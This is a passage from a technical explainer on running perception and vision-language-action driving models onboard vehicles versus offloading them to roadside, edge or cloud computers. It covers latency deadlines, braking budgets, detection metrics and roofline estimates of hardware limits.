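# Running complex perception models in vehicles: limits of onboard computing and offloading to roadside, edge and cloud

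## What perception models do in a vehicle and where they can run

A vehicle that drives itself, or helps a driver steer and brake, needs an up-to-date description of the other vehicles, pedestrians, lanes, signs and traffic lights around it. Perception models are neural networks that produce this description by turning data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) into a list of objects with their positions and types. Today these models normally run onboard, on hardware inside the vehicle, and need no network. A vehicle can also offload some or all of the computation, which means sending it to another computer and using the result. Engineers consider offloading because more accurate models generally need more computing, and a car has little room, power and cooling to spare for computers.

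### From camera frame to brake command

A car's front camera captures a frame showing a pedestrian standing at the kerb. In the recordings that the robotaxi company Waymo publishes for researchers, each such frame is 1,920 by 1,280 pixels, or 59 megabits before compression, and the camera captures ten frames a second. *TURBO*, by Schafhalter, Krentsel and colleagues, presents a system for sharing driving computations between car and cloud and describes the usual sequence for processing a frame.

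An object detector draws a box round each object it recognises and labels it, in this case as "pedestrian". A tracker links the new box to boxes from earlier frames, so the software can follow one person and estimate their speed and heading. A motion prediction model then extends the track into the future. The models that Schafhalter and colleagues used take one second of past movement and a detailed map, and predict each road user's position three, five and eight seconds ahead. The planner chooses a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions, and the controller converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking, in this case slowing the car.

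If the detector misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian has no track or predicted path, so the planner will not brake for them. A miss in a single frame may do no harm, since the next frame arrives a tenth of a second later. A late detection can do as much damage as a missed one, because the scene has changed by the time the planner uses it. All the stages share one time limit, and designers try to beat human reaction times, which Schafhalter and colleagues put at 0.39 to 1.2 seconds.

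### Model families, from light to heavy

Single-image detectors need the least computing. They process each camera's picture separately and mark objects with two-dimensional boxes. Developers often release them in several sizes. The smallest of the nine EfficientDet models has 3.9 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) and performs 2.5 billion arithmetic operations per image. The largest has 77 million parameters and performs 410 billion operations, 164 times as many. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the smallest model scores 34.3% for accuracy and the largest 54.4%.

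Flat boxes don't show how far away objects are, and a lorry that spans two cameras appears twice. Bird's-eye-view models address both problems. They extract features, the intermediate numbers a network computes between its input and its output, from every camera image and project them onto one shared grid of the ground as seen from above. Placing features on this grid is difficult because a pixel gives only an object's direction, not its distance. Many models estimate a depth for each pixel, which takes time and can introduce errors. *FastBEVFusion* (Sanitz, Gülsoylu and colleagues, 2026) skips that step. It spreads each image feature evenly along its line of sight, builds a second grid from lidar, which measures distance directly, and trains a single attention layer to match parts of the camera grid to parts of the lidar grid. The faster of its two versions takes 17 milliseconds (ms) per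 frame on a desktop graphics card, and about two thirds of that time is spent extracting the features.

In a pipeline of separate modules, engineers may tune the perception module for detection scores that are only weakly connected with good planning, as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. End-to-end driving models join the stages into one network and train it on the driving it produces. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, date the industry's decisive turn to this design to 2024 and 2025. Perception still happens inside such a network and still takes the most computation. Parsa, Han and Choi (2026), in *Can the Cloud Drive?*, estimate that one pass of a typical end-to-end model takes 1.7 trillion operations, of which 1.64 trillion come before the planning part. But because perception is no longer a separate program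 that can be moved to another computer as it stands, engineers have to split the network between two layers to offload it.

The heaviest models are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, reason in text-like tokens and output a driving path. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down one pass of Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters. The model encodes the images as tokens, processes them with its text input, generates about 16 tokens of reasoning one at a time, and then refines random noise into a trajectory over eight steps. The pass took 717 ms on a workstation graphics card, including 272 ms to generate the reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports 99 ms for an earlier model in the series on the same kind of card, so latency figures are hard to interpret without the model version, software and settings.

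Writing output token by token is slow because the chip must reread billions of parameters from memory for every token, and it does little arithmetic with them. When Parsa and colleagues profiled Alpamayo, the reasoning and trajectory steps accounted for roughly 80% of the time but about 3% of the operations. A chip's advertised peak speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) is therefore a poor guide to how fast such a model will run.

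Generating text takes time, so developers limit it where they can. The model in *AUGUstus* (2026) outputs a trajectory in 83 ms on a real vehicle with written explanations switched off; a 166-token explanation takes about 4.5 seconds on a data-centre chip. Alpamayo 2 Edge, the 2-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), writes out its reasoning only when a situation requires it, and takes 160 to 190 ms on the company's in-vehicle computer. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes dual-system designs, which pair a slow reasoning model with a fast specialised one that does the driving.

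The table gives rough figures for the differences. The detector figures come from Schafhalter and colleagues. The others are estimates by Parsa and colleagues based on one reference model per class, so a small model such as Alpamayo 2 Edge would need much less than the last row shows.

| Model | Trillion operations per pass | Onboard TOPS at ten passes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest EfficientDet, one image | 0.0025 | – |
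| Largest EfficientDet, one image | 0.41 | – |
| End-to-end driving model | 1.7 | 85 |
| Vision-language model (adds reasoning in words) | 24.7 | 1,235 |
| Vision-language-action model | 60 | 3,000 |

This ranks the models by how much computing they need, which does not determine how well they drive. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only end-to-end model with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Alpamayo 1.5. The smaller model outperformed both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated driving.

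### Scoring a detector: mAP and NDS

Mean average precision (mAP) scores a detection model on the boxes it predicts. A predicted box counts as correct if it lies close enough to a real object of the same class. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model detects. Reporting more low-confidence boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean of AP over all classes.

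Schafhalter and colleagues give an example from a street scene. A small EfficientDet model finds the two nearby vehicles but misses a pedestrian at the side of the road, for an mAP of 25%. The largest model finds the pedestrian and both vehicles but misplaces the box on a distant vehicle, for an mAP of 75%. These scores make sense if the scene has two classes, with vehicles at 50% for both models and pedestrians rising from 0% to 100%. Detecting one pedestrian raises mAP by 50 points only because there are no others in the scene. In a test set with thousands of pedestrians, the same miss would barely change the average. mAP also gives the miss the same weight whether the pedestrian was about to step into the road or was walking away from it.

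Much research on bird's-eye-view models uses *nuScenes* (2019), a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore by two cars with six cameras each. Other benchmarks measure how much the predicted box overlaps the real one, but a pedestrian is so narrow that a slightly misplaced box may not overlap at all. nuScenes instead uses the distance between box centres on the ground, and averages AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. mAP scores from nuScenes and COCO therefore measure different things and are not directly comparable.

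The nuScenes detection score, NDS, adds the quality of the boxes:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, e))]

Here e is each of five average errors in turn: position in metres, size, orientation in radians, speed in metres per second, and attributes such as sitting or standing. Suppose a model has an mAP of 0.60 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20. The five bracketed terms add up to 3.6, so NDS is (3.0 + 3.6) / 10 = 0.66.

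The errors are measured only on predicted boxes that match a real object. A missed pedestrian has no such box, so the miss lowers the mAP half of the score and normally leaves the other half unchanged. One model can therefore miss many more pedestrians than another and score only slightly lower. If AP for pedestrians falls from 80% to 60% while the other nine classes stay the same, mAP drops by two points and NDS by one.

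### Four places to compute

The vehicle's own computer gets sensor data immediately and works in a tunnel as well as in a city, but its capacity is limited. According to Schafhalter and colleagues, NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chip performs over ten times as many operations per second as the company's DRIVE Orin chip for cars. However, one H100 cost $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024, as much as a new Tesla Model 3. Computing and cooling also drain an electric car's battery. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) nevertheless describes a driving system that runs entirely inside the vehicle.

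A roadside unit is a fixed installation with a radio and often its own sensors and computer. Its main advantage is its position, because a camera on a pole can cover the far side of a parked lorry. In *MIC-BEV* (2025), a detection model for roadside cameras, using four cameras instead of one raised mAP from 0.451 to 0.793. It also cut the speed from 15.1 to 8.8 frames per second on one data-centre graphics card, so roadside hardware has the same trade-off between accuracy and speed as hardware in a car. Roadside units help only on stretches of road where someone has paid to install them.

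Edge servers are located near the mobile network's base stations. According to Parsa and colleagues, data takes 0.5 to 10 ms to travel from a base station to an edge server. For a site within 150 km, transmission through the fibre takes only about 1 ms of that time, and switching and waiting take the rest. Many vehicles share the server's chips, which saves money because a private car is parked for about 95% of the day and an expensive onboard computer would be idle during that time. However, requests to a shared server may have to queue.

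Cloud data centres have the most computing power and can run the largest models, but they may be far from the vehicle. When Schafhalter and colleagues tested their system on the road, the nearest H100 GPU they could rent was 600 miles away.

### The time one frame takes

Latency is the time between two events, here between capturing a frame and having a usable result. For a model on a remote computer, Schafhalter and colleagues write it as

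T = t_exec + t_RTT + S / b

The execution time t_exec is the time the remote computer takes to process the frame. The round-trip time t_RTT is the time a small message takes to travel to that computer and back. S is the size of the data, and b is the bandwidth, the amount of data the link carries per second. A nearer server shortens the round trip but does not increase the bandwidth of the uplink, the connection from the vehicle to the network.

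For the frame with the pedestrian, a mid-sized detector, EfficientDet-D4, takes 548 ms on an Orin chip, including the time to prepare the image, and 45 ms on an H100. Offloading adds the network round trip, which took 58.9 ms in the road test, and the time to upload the frame. Uploading all 59 megabits at 100 megabits per second takes 590 ms, which brings the total to about 694 ms, longer than processing the frame onboard. The system in the road test instead sent a heavily compressed image of 19 kilobytes, which took 5.6 ms. With that upload time, the total is about 110 ms plus the time to compress the image. Compression also reduces accuracy somewhat.

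All this applies when the network and the remote computers are responding quickly. Tail latency is the delay of the slowest few results, for example the slowest 1 in 100. At ten frames a second, a 1-in-100 delay occurs on average every ten seconds, and a 1-in-100,000 delay about every 2.8 hours of driving. In the worst 5% of measurements in the road test, bandwidth was 0.8 megabits per second or less, so sending even the 19-kilobyte image would take at least 190 ms. The slowest round trips took hundreds of milliseconds. Schafhalter and colleagues suspect that their antenna caused the poor results, and they cite measurements from other moving vehicles in which the middle half of uplink speeds ranged from 80 to 160 megabits per second. Waiting for a chip in a remote computer can also add delay. Parsa and colleagues calculate that an operator typically needs 15 to 25% more chips than the average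 load would suggest to keep overlong waits down to 1 in 100,000.

### Accuracy, speed and onboard resources

The nuScenes cameras deliver a new frame every 83 ms. The 17 ms version of FastBEVFusion keeps up easily and scores 65.9 NDS. SparseLIF, one of the most accurate models in the comparison by Sanitz and colleagues, scores 74.6 but takes 340 ms, even on a data-centre chip. At 120 km/h a car covers about 0.6 metres in 17 ms and 11 metres in 340 ms.

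A vehicle's perception system cannot maximize accuracy, speed and economy of onboard resources at the same time. Faster hardware narrows the gap between speed and accuracy, but it costs more, produces more heat and reduces battery range. Offloading eases the conflict by using hardware elsewhere, but the better result then depends on a network that the vehicle does not control. Schafhalter and colleagues therefore keep an onboard model running at all times as a fallback, so the car still has its ordinary result if the remote one is late.

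### Remote assistance and cloud training

Self-driving cars already use mobile networks for remote assistance, in which a human operator helps with occasional hard cases. For example, a car that cannot find a way through a construction zone sends its camera feeds to an operator, who draws a route for it or answers a question. Tesla's 2025 robotaxi pilot in Austin had remote monitoring, and operators could intervene if necessary, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Remote assistance is easy to confuse with offloading, which involves no person and may happen several times a second.

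Training a model in the cloud is different from offloading. Developers collect recordings from the fleet, retrain the model on the difficult ones, distil it (train a small model to imitate the large one) and send the new version to the cars. Halos, NVIDIA's safety system for automated driving, uses separate computers for training, for simulation and in the vehicle (NVIDIA, 2026). A car can keep driving with a model trained in a data centre even if it loses its connection for a week, whereas a car that relies on offloading would miss the result for the next frame.

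## Setting the deadline for a perception result

A deadline is the longest time a perception result may take and still be useful for the driving decision. It depends on how far ahead an obstacle becomes visible, how fast the vehicle is moving and how hard it can brake. Engineers can therefore calculate it for a given road and speed before they compare computers or networks.

### The reaction budget for a stationary obstacle

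Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a broken-down lorry, which becomes visible at distance s. During a delay of τ seconds the car keeps its speed and covers v × τ metres. It then brakes with a constant deceleration a, and needs another v²/(2a) metres to stop. It avoids a collision if

v × τ + v²/(2a) < s

Dividing by v and rearranging gives the longest delay the car can afford, which Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, call the reaction-time budget:

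τ_react = s/v − v/(2a)

A car travelling at 60 mph (26.8 m/s) and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 60 metres to stop. If a stationary lorry becomes visible at 80 metres, the car must start braking within 20 metres, which it covers in about 0.75 seconds. If a bend hides the lorry until 62 metres, only about 0.08 seconds remain. The car travels 2.7 metres during each 100 ms of delay.

Slowing down allows more time for a perception result, because the car takes longer to reach the obstacle and less time to stop. At 40 mph, the same 62 metres leave about two seconds before the car must brake. Rain reduces this time because the car brakes more slowly on a wet road. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses a friction coefficient of 0.25 for wet asphalt, which limits deceleration to about 2.5 m/s². From 60 mph the car would then need 146 metres to brake, so no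 computer would be fast enough for an obstacle visible at 80 metres. The car would have to slow to about 44 mph to have even 100 ms before it must brake.

*Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to moving road users, but it measures the distance to where the other road user will be and requires the car to slow only to that road user's speed. It also reserves a tenth of the distance as a safety margin.

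### Sensors, software and brakes

Sharma and colleagues count only network and inference time against the budget because the other delays are the same wherever the model runs, but those delays still use up time. *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023) divides a car's reaction time into the wait for the next sensor frame, the computation itself, and stalls while the software finishes earlier work. At ten camera frames a second, the wait for the next frame alone can last 100 ms.

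Passing data between programs on the same computer can take longer than running them. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) measured a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle took 522 ms on average to get from perception to a decision, and 369 ms of that was spent passing messages. Letting the programs share memory instead cut the total to 290 ms, which shortens an emergency stop from 40 mph by 4.1 metres.

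The brakes also take time to respond to a command. *4C* (Liu, Liu and Shi, 2021) lists delays of 120 to 362 ms for five production cars. In the 80-metre example, this delay and the wait for a frame could leave as little as 290 ms for everything else. In the 62-metre example, the brake delay alone exceeds the budget.

### Why a slower model can brake earlier

An obstacle may be in view for some time before a model recognises it. Sharma and colleagues call this the detection delay, and add it to the other two terms:

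detection delay + network delay + inference time < τ_react

Suppose the lorry becomes visible at 80 metres, and a model that takes 95 ms per frame doesn't recognise it until it is 62 metres away. The car covers those 18 metres in 0.67 seconds, so the result arrives 0.77 seconds after the lorry becomes visible, and the car hits it. With a slower model that takes 400 ms but recognises the lorry in the first frame where it is visible, the car stops with about nine metres to spare.

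A faster model gets more attempts to detect a person before a collision. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) uses latency to determine how many frames a car can process in that time, and recall as the chance of detecting the person in each frame. If half a second is available, a model with 70% recall that takes 100 ms gets five attempts and misses the person in all of them 0.24% of the time. A model with 90% recall that takes 250 ms gets two attempts and misses in both 1% of the time. However, this calculation overstates the fast model's advantage because it assumes that misses are independent. A pedestrian who is too small to detect in one frame will probably be missed again a tenth of a second later, because they will appear almost the same size.

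Many systems also wait for several detections before braking, to avoid reacting to a false one. Hsiao and colleagues assume five confirming frames, so in their formula each extra 100 ms of processing per frame adds 600 ms to the reaction time. Network delay does not have to multiply this way, because a car can send the next frame before it receives the previous result.

### A braking test with a remote GPU

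Sharma and colleagues tested these ideas in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car, a truck and a motorbike each drove towards a stationary obstacle about 300 metres ahead, at 20, 40 and 60 mph. A front camera recorded ten frames a second. Detection ran either on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer of the kind used onboard, or on a server with an RTX A5000 graphics card. The control software always ran in the vehicle.

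They first timed the five sizes of YOLO11, a family of single-image detectors. The accuracy scores come from the models' documentation and were measured on the COCO photographs.

| YOLO11 model | mAP (%) | Onboard inference (ms) | Remote inference (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 39.5 | 79 | 19 |
| Small | 47.0 | 88 | 19 |
| Medium | 51.5 | 95 | 21 |
| Large | 53.4 | 126 | 28 |
| Extra-large | 54.7 | 126 | 29 |

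With a limit of 100 ms, the medium model was the most accurate that could run onboard, while the remote GPU could run the extra-large one. The researchers simulated the network by adding delays measured by sending camera frames over Wi-Fi and 5G to an Amazon data centre in Los Angeles.

At the median round trip of 22 ms, the remote set-up detected the obstacle almost 20 metres sooner than the onboard set-up, braked earlier and stopped farther from the obstacle. At 40 or 60 mph, the onboard set-up often stopped in or near the zone the researchers had marked as unsafe.

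Faster computing explains little of this lead. The remote result took about 51 ms, including the round trip, against 95 ms onboard, and a car at 60 mph travels only 1.2 metres in the 44 ms saved. Most of the benefit must have come from the extra-large model's sensitivity. That raises a doubt about the comparison, because the same model could also have run onboard in 126 ms. At 60 mph, the car would travel 0.8 metres further in the additional 31 ms, far less than the lead the model seems to provide. The model would have had to skip some frames to keep up with the camera, but the 100 ms limit excluded it before the braking test began.

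The remote set-up did worse when the network was slow. With round trips of 55 to 65 ms, it still left adequate margins at lower speeds, but a truck at high speed braked too late. When delays were among the slowest 1%, trucks became unsafe even at 40 mph. Heavy vehicles have little margin because they need longer to stop. Sharma and colleagues also report that at 55 to 65 ms the remote and onboard set-ups braked at similar distances. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, since the remote model still detected the obstacle in the same place and the vehicle travels only about a metre during the added delay.

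Competition from other programs for the processor slowed inference on both the Orin and the remote GPU. Even a light extra load raised the Orin's inference time to 100–150 ms. The remote GPU was less affected, but under moderate load it too missed the safety limit at 60 mph. In a further test at 40 mph, both set-ups detected a pedestrian later than a bicycle or a car, and the remote model's lead shrank.

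The results support the cloud as the better place to run perception only under the simulated conditions. The researchers injected delays into a simulation, so the vehicles never lost a connection or moved between base stations. The median delay was 22 ms, well below the 58.9 ms that Schafhalter and colleagues measured on the road. Each frame was only 20 kilobytes, so the single camera needed 1.6 megabits per second, whereas Parsa and colleagues allow 50 to 200 megabits per second for a vehicle that uploads data from six cameras, lidar and radar. Because the obstacle was always in the vehicle's path, braking too readily would not have worsened a model's results.

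The paper's formula for queueing is also unsuitable for a camera. It estimates the time from a frame's arrival to its result as

inference time / (1 − frame rate × inference time)

For the medium model onboard, this gives 0.095 / (1 − 0.95), or 1.9 seconds. By that estimate, the remote GPU would be quicker even with a round trip of 1.8 seconds. But the formula describes requests that arrive at random and take random amounts of time to process, so several sometimes arrive together. A camera delivers a frame exactly every 100 ms, and a computer that needs a steady 95 ms finishes each one before the next arrives, so no queue forms. Without a queueing delay, the remote GPU returns a result sooner if the round trip is shorter than 66 ms, the difference between the two inference times. The braking results come from the simulation, so this error doesn't affect them.

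### Where 100 ms and 300 ms come from

Researchers commonly use 100 ms as the deadline for reactive control, which means steering and braking in response to what the car has just seen. Lin, Zhang and colleagues chose this limit in *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (2018) because they argued that a self-driving car should react faster than any human. They put ordinary drivers' reactions at 600 to 850 ms and the fastest possible human action at 100 to 150 ms. *4C* calculates that a car travelling at 40 km/h has 90 ms for each decision if it updates its decisions every metre. Parsa and colleagues derive the same 100 ms limit from a planner that runs ten times a second.

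Human reaction times only weakly support such a tight limit. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) cites 600 to 700 ms for typical drivers and about 330 ms for elite racing drivers who only had to press a button, so a system with a 300 ms delay would be faster than both groups.

It is more informative to find the delay at which a car crashes. In *COLA*, the researchers held back the control command for longer and longer until that happened. The limits apply to the whole chain from sensor to command:

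| Scenario | Speed | Distance | Longest safe delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | 20 km/h | 10 m | 622 ms |
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | 35 km/h | 10 m | 411 ms |
| Vehicle cuts in | 25 km/h | 4.7 m | 236 ms |
| Cut-in from a hidden position | 25 km/h | 3.9 m | 160 ms |

Hsiao and colleagues ran nine simulated scenarios at different frame rates. The hardest, in which the car ahead swerved away at 40 mph to reveal a stationary obstacle, required six frames a second, or one every 167 ms. Five of the scenarios required less than one frame a second. The requirement also varied between cameras on the same car. In the hardest scenario, the side cameras could take 500 ms or more per frame.

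A deadline of 100 ms is therefore a reasonable default for close traffic at town speeds, though many situations allow a longer one. It doesn't guarantee safety, as the 62-metre example shows.

Even when the average latency is below the deadline, some frames can miss it. Lin and colleagues recommend judging a system by its tail latency, for example the slowest 1 frame in 10,000. *COLA* reports a measured average of 74 ms and a worst case of 203 ms for Baidu's Apollo driving software. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that closer and denser obstacles take longer to process, so delays tend to grow when the vehicle has the least time to react.

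Parsa and colleagues use the 300 ms deadline for results that improve slower planning, such as deciding whether to change lanes, but that the car doesn't need for its next movement. They allow it only if an onboard controller can still react within 100 ms. They assume the 300 ms figure for their model rather than deriving it from a driving task. At 60 mph, a car travels eight metres in 300 ms.

The choice between the two deadlines can determine whether offloading looks possible. Parsa and colleagues modelled 432 combinations of network, traffic and offloading method for a vision-language-action model in New York City in 2026. None met the 100 ms deadline, while 293 met the 300 ms one. General-purpose models are much slower. When they drove a real Toyota Corolla in *DrivingBench* (2026), the median time to issue a motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Fable.

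### Streaming accuracy

Ordinary accuracy scores compare a result with the frame it came from, however long the model took. By the time the result arrives, the objects have moved. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, introduced streaming accuracy to account for this. At each moment tᵢ, their test takes the latest result that the software has finished and compares it with the true positions of the objects at tᵢ. Written as a loss,

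L_streaming = L({(yᵢ, ŷ_φ(tᵢ))})

where yᵢ is the true state of the scene, φ(tᵢ) picks out the last result finished before tᵢ, and L is any ordinary measure of error. A slow model loses points because its boxes lag behind, with no need for a fixed deadline.

Li and colleagues tested detectors on street video at 30 frames a second. An accurate detector that took 700 ms per frame had an average precision (AP) of 38.0 under ordinary scoring, but only 6.2 under streaming scoring, which compares each frame with the latest result available at that moment. A detector fast enough to process every frame scored only 6.0 because it missed too many objects. The best single detector took 57 ms, nearly two frame intervals, and scored 12.0.

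A simple forecast of where objects would be when the result arrived, together with better timing of which frames to process, raised the score further, to 16.7. Switching to a slower, more accurate version of the detector, which took 93 ms, then raised it to 17.8. Unlimited GPUs raised this only to 20.3, because extra GPUs let a system process more frames at once but don't finish any of them sooner.

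Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, extended the test to three-dimensional detection on nuScenes. They point out that a result can be twice as old as the model's latency before it is replaced. If a model takes 500 ms, its result is 500 ms old when it arrives, and the car must rely on it for another 500 ms until the next one is ready.

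In their tests, the best model depended on the hardware. On a fast desktop card, the bird's-eye-view model BEVFormer beat BEVDet, with a streaming mAP of 0.310 against 0.289. On an older, slower card, BEVFormer ran at only 0.3 frames a second and scored 0.074, while BEVDet scored 0.254. On a Jetson Orin, Peng and colleagues' own model scored 0.304 when the car reused the last result. Speeding the model up from 1.8 to 3.4 frames a second raised this to 0.334, and assuming that each object kept its current velocity raised it almost as much, to 0.331. Their learned motion forecast reached 0.353 without any speed-up.

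Streaming accuracy still measures detection, and better detection may not lead to better driving. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) measures whether running a detector at higher resolution improves the car's decision. In one nuScenes frame, the higher resolution revealed a bus that the detector had missed at lower resolution, but the software misjudged the bus's position and braked hard even though the bus was outside the car's path. The method limits average computation but sets no deadline for each frame, so it doesn't account for the harm that a late result can do.

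## Measuring what the onboard computer can run

Once engineers know the deadline, they can check whether the vehicle's computer meets it. They can rule out many models by calculation, either because the model doesn't fit in memory or because its theoretical minimum running time exceeds the deadline. They have to time the rest on the actual computer while the other driving software is running. A chip's advertised speed in TOPS is of little help in either the calculations or the timing tests.

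### What a TOPS figure leaves out

A chip's advertised speed depends on the number format and the type of network. NVIDIA rates the Jetson T5000, the robotics version of its Thor chip, at 2,070 trillion operations a second for 4-bit numbers and "sparse" networks, in which a fixed share of the weights are zero so that the chip can skip them. Without skipping, the speed is 1,035 trillion for 4-bit numbers and 517 trillion for 8-bit ones. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) uses 250 trillion to estimate how fast a robot model would run on this chip with 16-bit numbers. A developer with an ordinary 16-bit network therefore starts with about an eighth of the 2,070 trillion.

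TOPS figures also leave out memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. NVIDIA lists 254 TOPS for its Orin car chip and 1,000 for its successor, Thor, both for 8-bit numbers. Memory bandwidth rose by only a third between the two chips, from 205 to 273 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Thor can perform about 3,700 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

How much arithmetic the chip does per byte read from memory depends on the model. An image detector applies each weight at many positions in the picture, so it does many operations for each weight it reads. A model that generates text uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per token. With 8-bit weights, that is two operations per byte, so Thor runs at less than 0.1% of its peak speed.

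Data centres reduce this waste by processing many users' requests together, so that one read of the weights serves all of them. A car processes only its own surroundings and can't wait for more frames to accumulate. Waymo says its onboard computer often works on small batches, and that its engineers optimise for actual speed on those batches.

### The roofline method

A roofline estimate gives the shortest time in which a computer could run a model. For each operation in the network, it compares the time needed for the arithmetic with the time needed to move the data, and takes the longer of the two because a chip can do both at once. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, write it as

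T = Σ max(operations / arithmetic speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

The roofline model is named after the shape of its graph, which plots computing speed against the number of arithmetic operations per byte of data moved to or from memory. The line slopes upwards while memory bandwidth limits speed, then runs flat at the chip's peak speed.

The lunar rover study applied this formula to one model on two chips. An RTX 5090 desktop graphics card, for which the study gives 210 trillion operations a second and 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth, needs at least 108 ms to run the model, and its arithmetic speed sets that limit. Thor has a higher arithmetic speed, 250 trillion operations a second, but needs at least 340 ms because its memory is much slower.

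Real programs take longer than the minimum time given by a roofline estimate. Jiang and colleagues compared their estimates with a robot model whose code other researchers had tuned for one graphics card, and the model ran at 73 to 83% of the predicted speed. The rover model took 225 ms on the RTX 5090, about twice its minimum. A roofline estimate can therefore rule out a model as too slow, but engineers have to measure the model's speed to confirm that it is fast enough.

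### A vision-language-action model on paper

Parsa and colleagues use the method to estimate how long a model like Alpamayo takes with 16-bit numbers. They assume 16 reasoning tokens, each of which requires the chip to read 15.6 GB of weights, and 17 trajectory steps that read 22.9 GB each:

16 × 15.6 + 17 × 22.9 = 249.6 + 389.3 ≈ 639 GB

NVIDIA's B300 data-centre chip has a peak memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. Parsa and colleagues expect a single request to achieve 70% of that, or 5,600 GB/s. At that rate, reading 639 GB takes 114 ms. Encoding the images and processing the prompt add 39 ms of arithmetic, for a total of 153 ms. Even this chip would miss a 100 ms deadline, without counting any network delay.

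The same reads take 2.3 seconds on Thor at its full memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s, and 3.1 seconds on Orin. A car at 60 mph covers 63 metres in the time Thor takes, slightly more than it needs to brake to a stop.

The trajectory part of the sum is probably much too large. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists the size of each part of the released Alpamayo-R1 model. Its weights total about 22 GB, so reading 22.9 GB per step amounts to rereading the whole model. But the trajectory steps use only the action decoder, which is 4.6 GB and runs ten times. With those figures, the trajectory steps read 46 GB instead of 389 GB, and the total falls to about 295 GB. The reads would then take 53 ms on the B300 and 1.1 seconds on Thor.

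Measurements by Li and colleagues support the lower total. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s according to NVIDIA. Reading 639 GB would take this card at least 357 ms, but the reasoning and trajectory steps together took only 285 ms after the team removed software overhead without changing what the model computes. The estimate for reasoning fits the measurements better, since each token took 11.2 ms and reading 15.6 GB would take at least 8.7 ms.

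Even the lower total of 295 GB is far too much for a car. To read it in 100 ms, a computer would need almost 3,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, about eleven times Thor's, even if it did nothing else in that time. Parsa and colleagues put the onboard requirement for such a model at 3,000 TOPS, but that figure covers only arithmetic, not memory reads. A computer with 3,000 TOPS and Thor's memory would still take more than a second to read the data.

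### Why published Alpamayo timings differ

NVIDIA measured the 99 ms latency of *Alpamayo-R1* on a card with less than a quarter of the B300's peak bandwidth. The figures in the table vary widely.

| Model version | Hardware | Time per pass (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Parsa and colleagues | B300 | 153 |
| *Alpamayo-R1*, as timed by NVIDIA | RTX PRO 6000 | 99 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, as released | RTX PRO 6000 | 717 |
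| Alpamayo 1.5, optimised by Li and colleagues | RTX PRO 6000 | 151 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, as released | Jetson Thor | 3,770 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, optimised by Li and colleagues | Jetson Thor | 944 |

The action decoder explains part of NVIDIA's low latency figure. It refines all 64 trajectory points in parallel over five steps, which takes 8.75 ms. When the model instead generated the trajectory as 127 separate tokens, that stage took 222 ms and the whole pass took 312 ms.

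The reasoning stage must also read far less data than Parsa and colleagues assume. It produced 40 tokens in 70 ms, or one every 1.75 ms. The card can read at most 3.1 GB in 1.75 ms, enough for about 1.6 billion parameters at 16 bits or 6 billion at 4 bits, so a 16-bit model with 10 billion parameters could not have generated tokens one by one at this speed. NVIDIA does not give the size or number format of the model it timed. Most of the paper's experiments use versions with 0.5 or 3 billion parameters and two cameras, while the released model takes images from four.

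The released model takes 3.77 seconds on Jetson Thor, far longer than its roofline minimum. Memory reads account for about 1.1 seconds of that, and the arithmetic for encoding images and processing the prompt accounts for roughly another quarter of a second. Software probably accounts for much of the rest. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed each stage of an earlier version on a small NVIDIA desktop computer. Preparing the inputs alone took about 250 ms. During the trajectory steps, the graphics processor was repeatedly idle while the software copied data unnecessarily and the main processor issued small tasks one at a time.

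Developers can remove some of this delay without changing the model. The unoptimised driving model in *AUGUstus* issued about 3,700 small tasks per frame. Recording the sequence of tasks once and replaying it cut the language stage from 92 to 33 ms on the same chip. A slow first measurement may therefore be due more to the code than to the hardware, so it's worth optimising the software before deciding to offload.

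### Testing with everything else running

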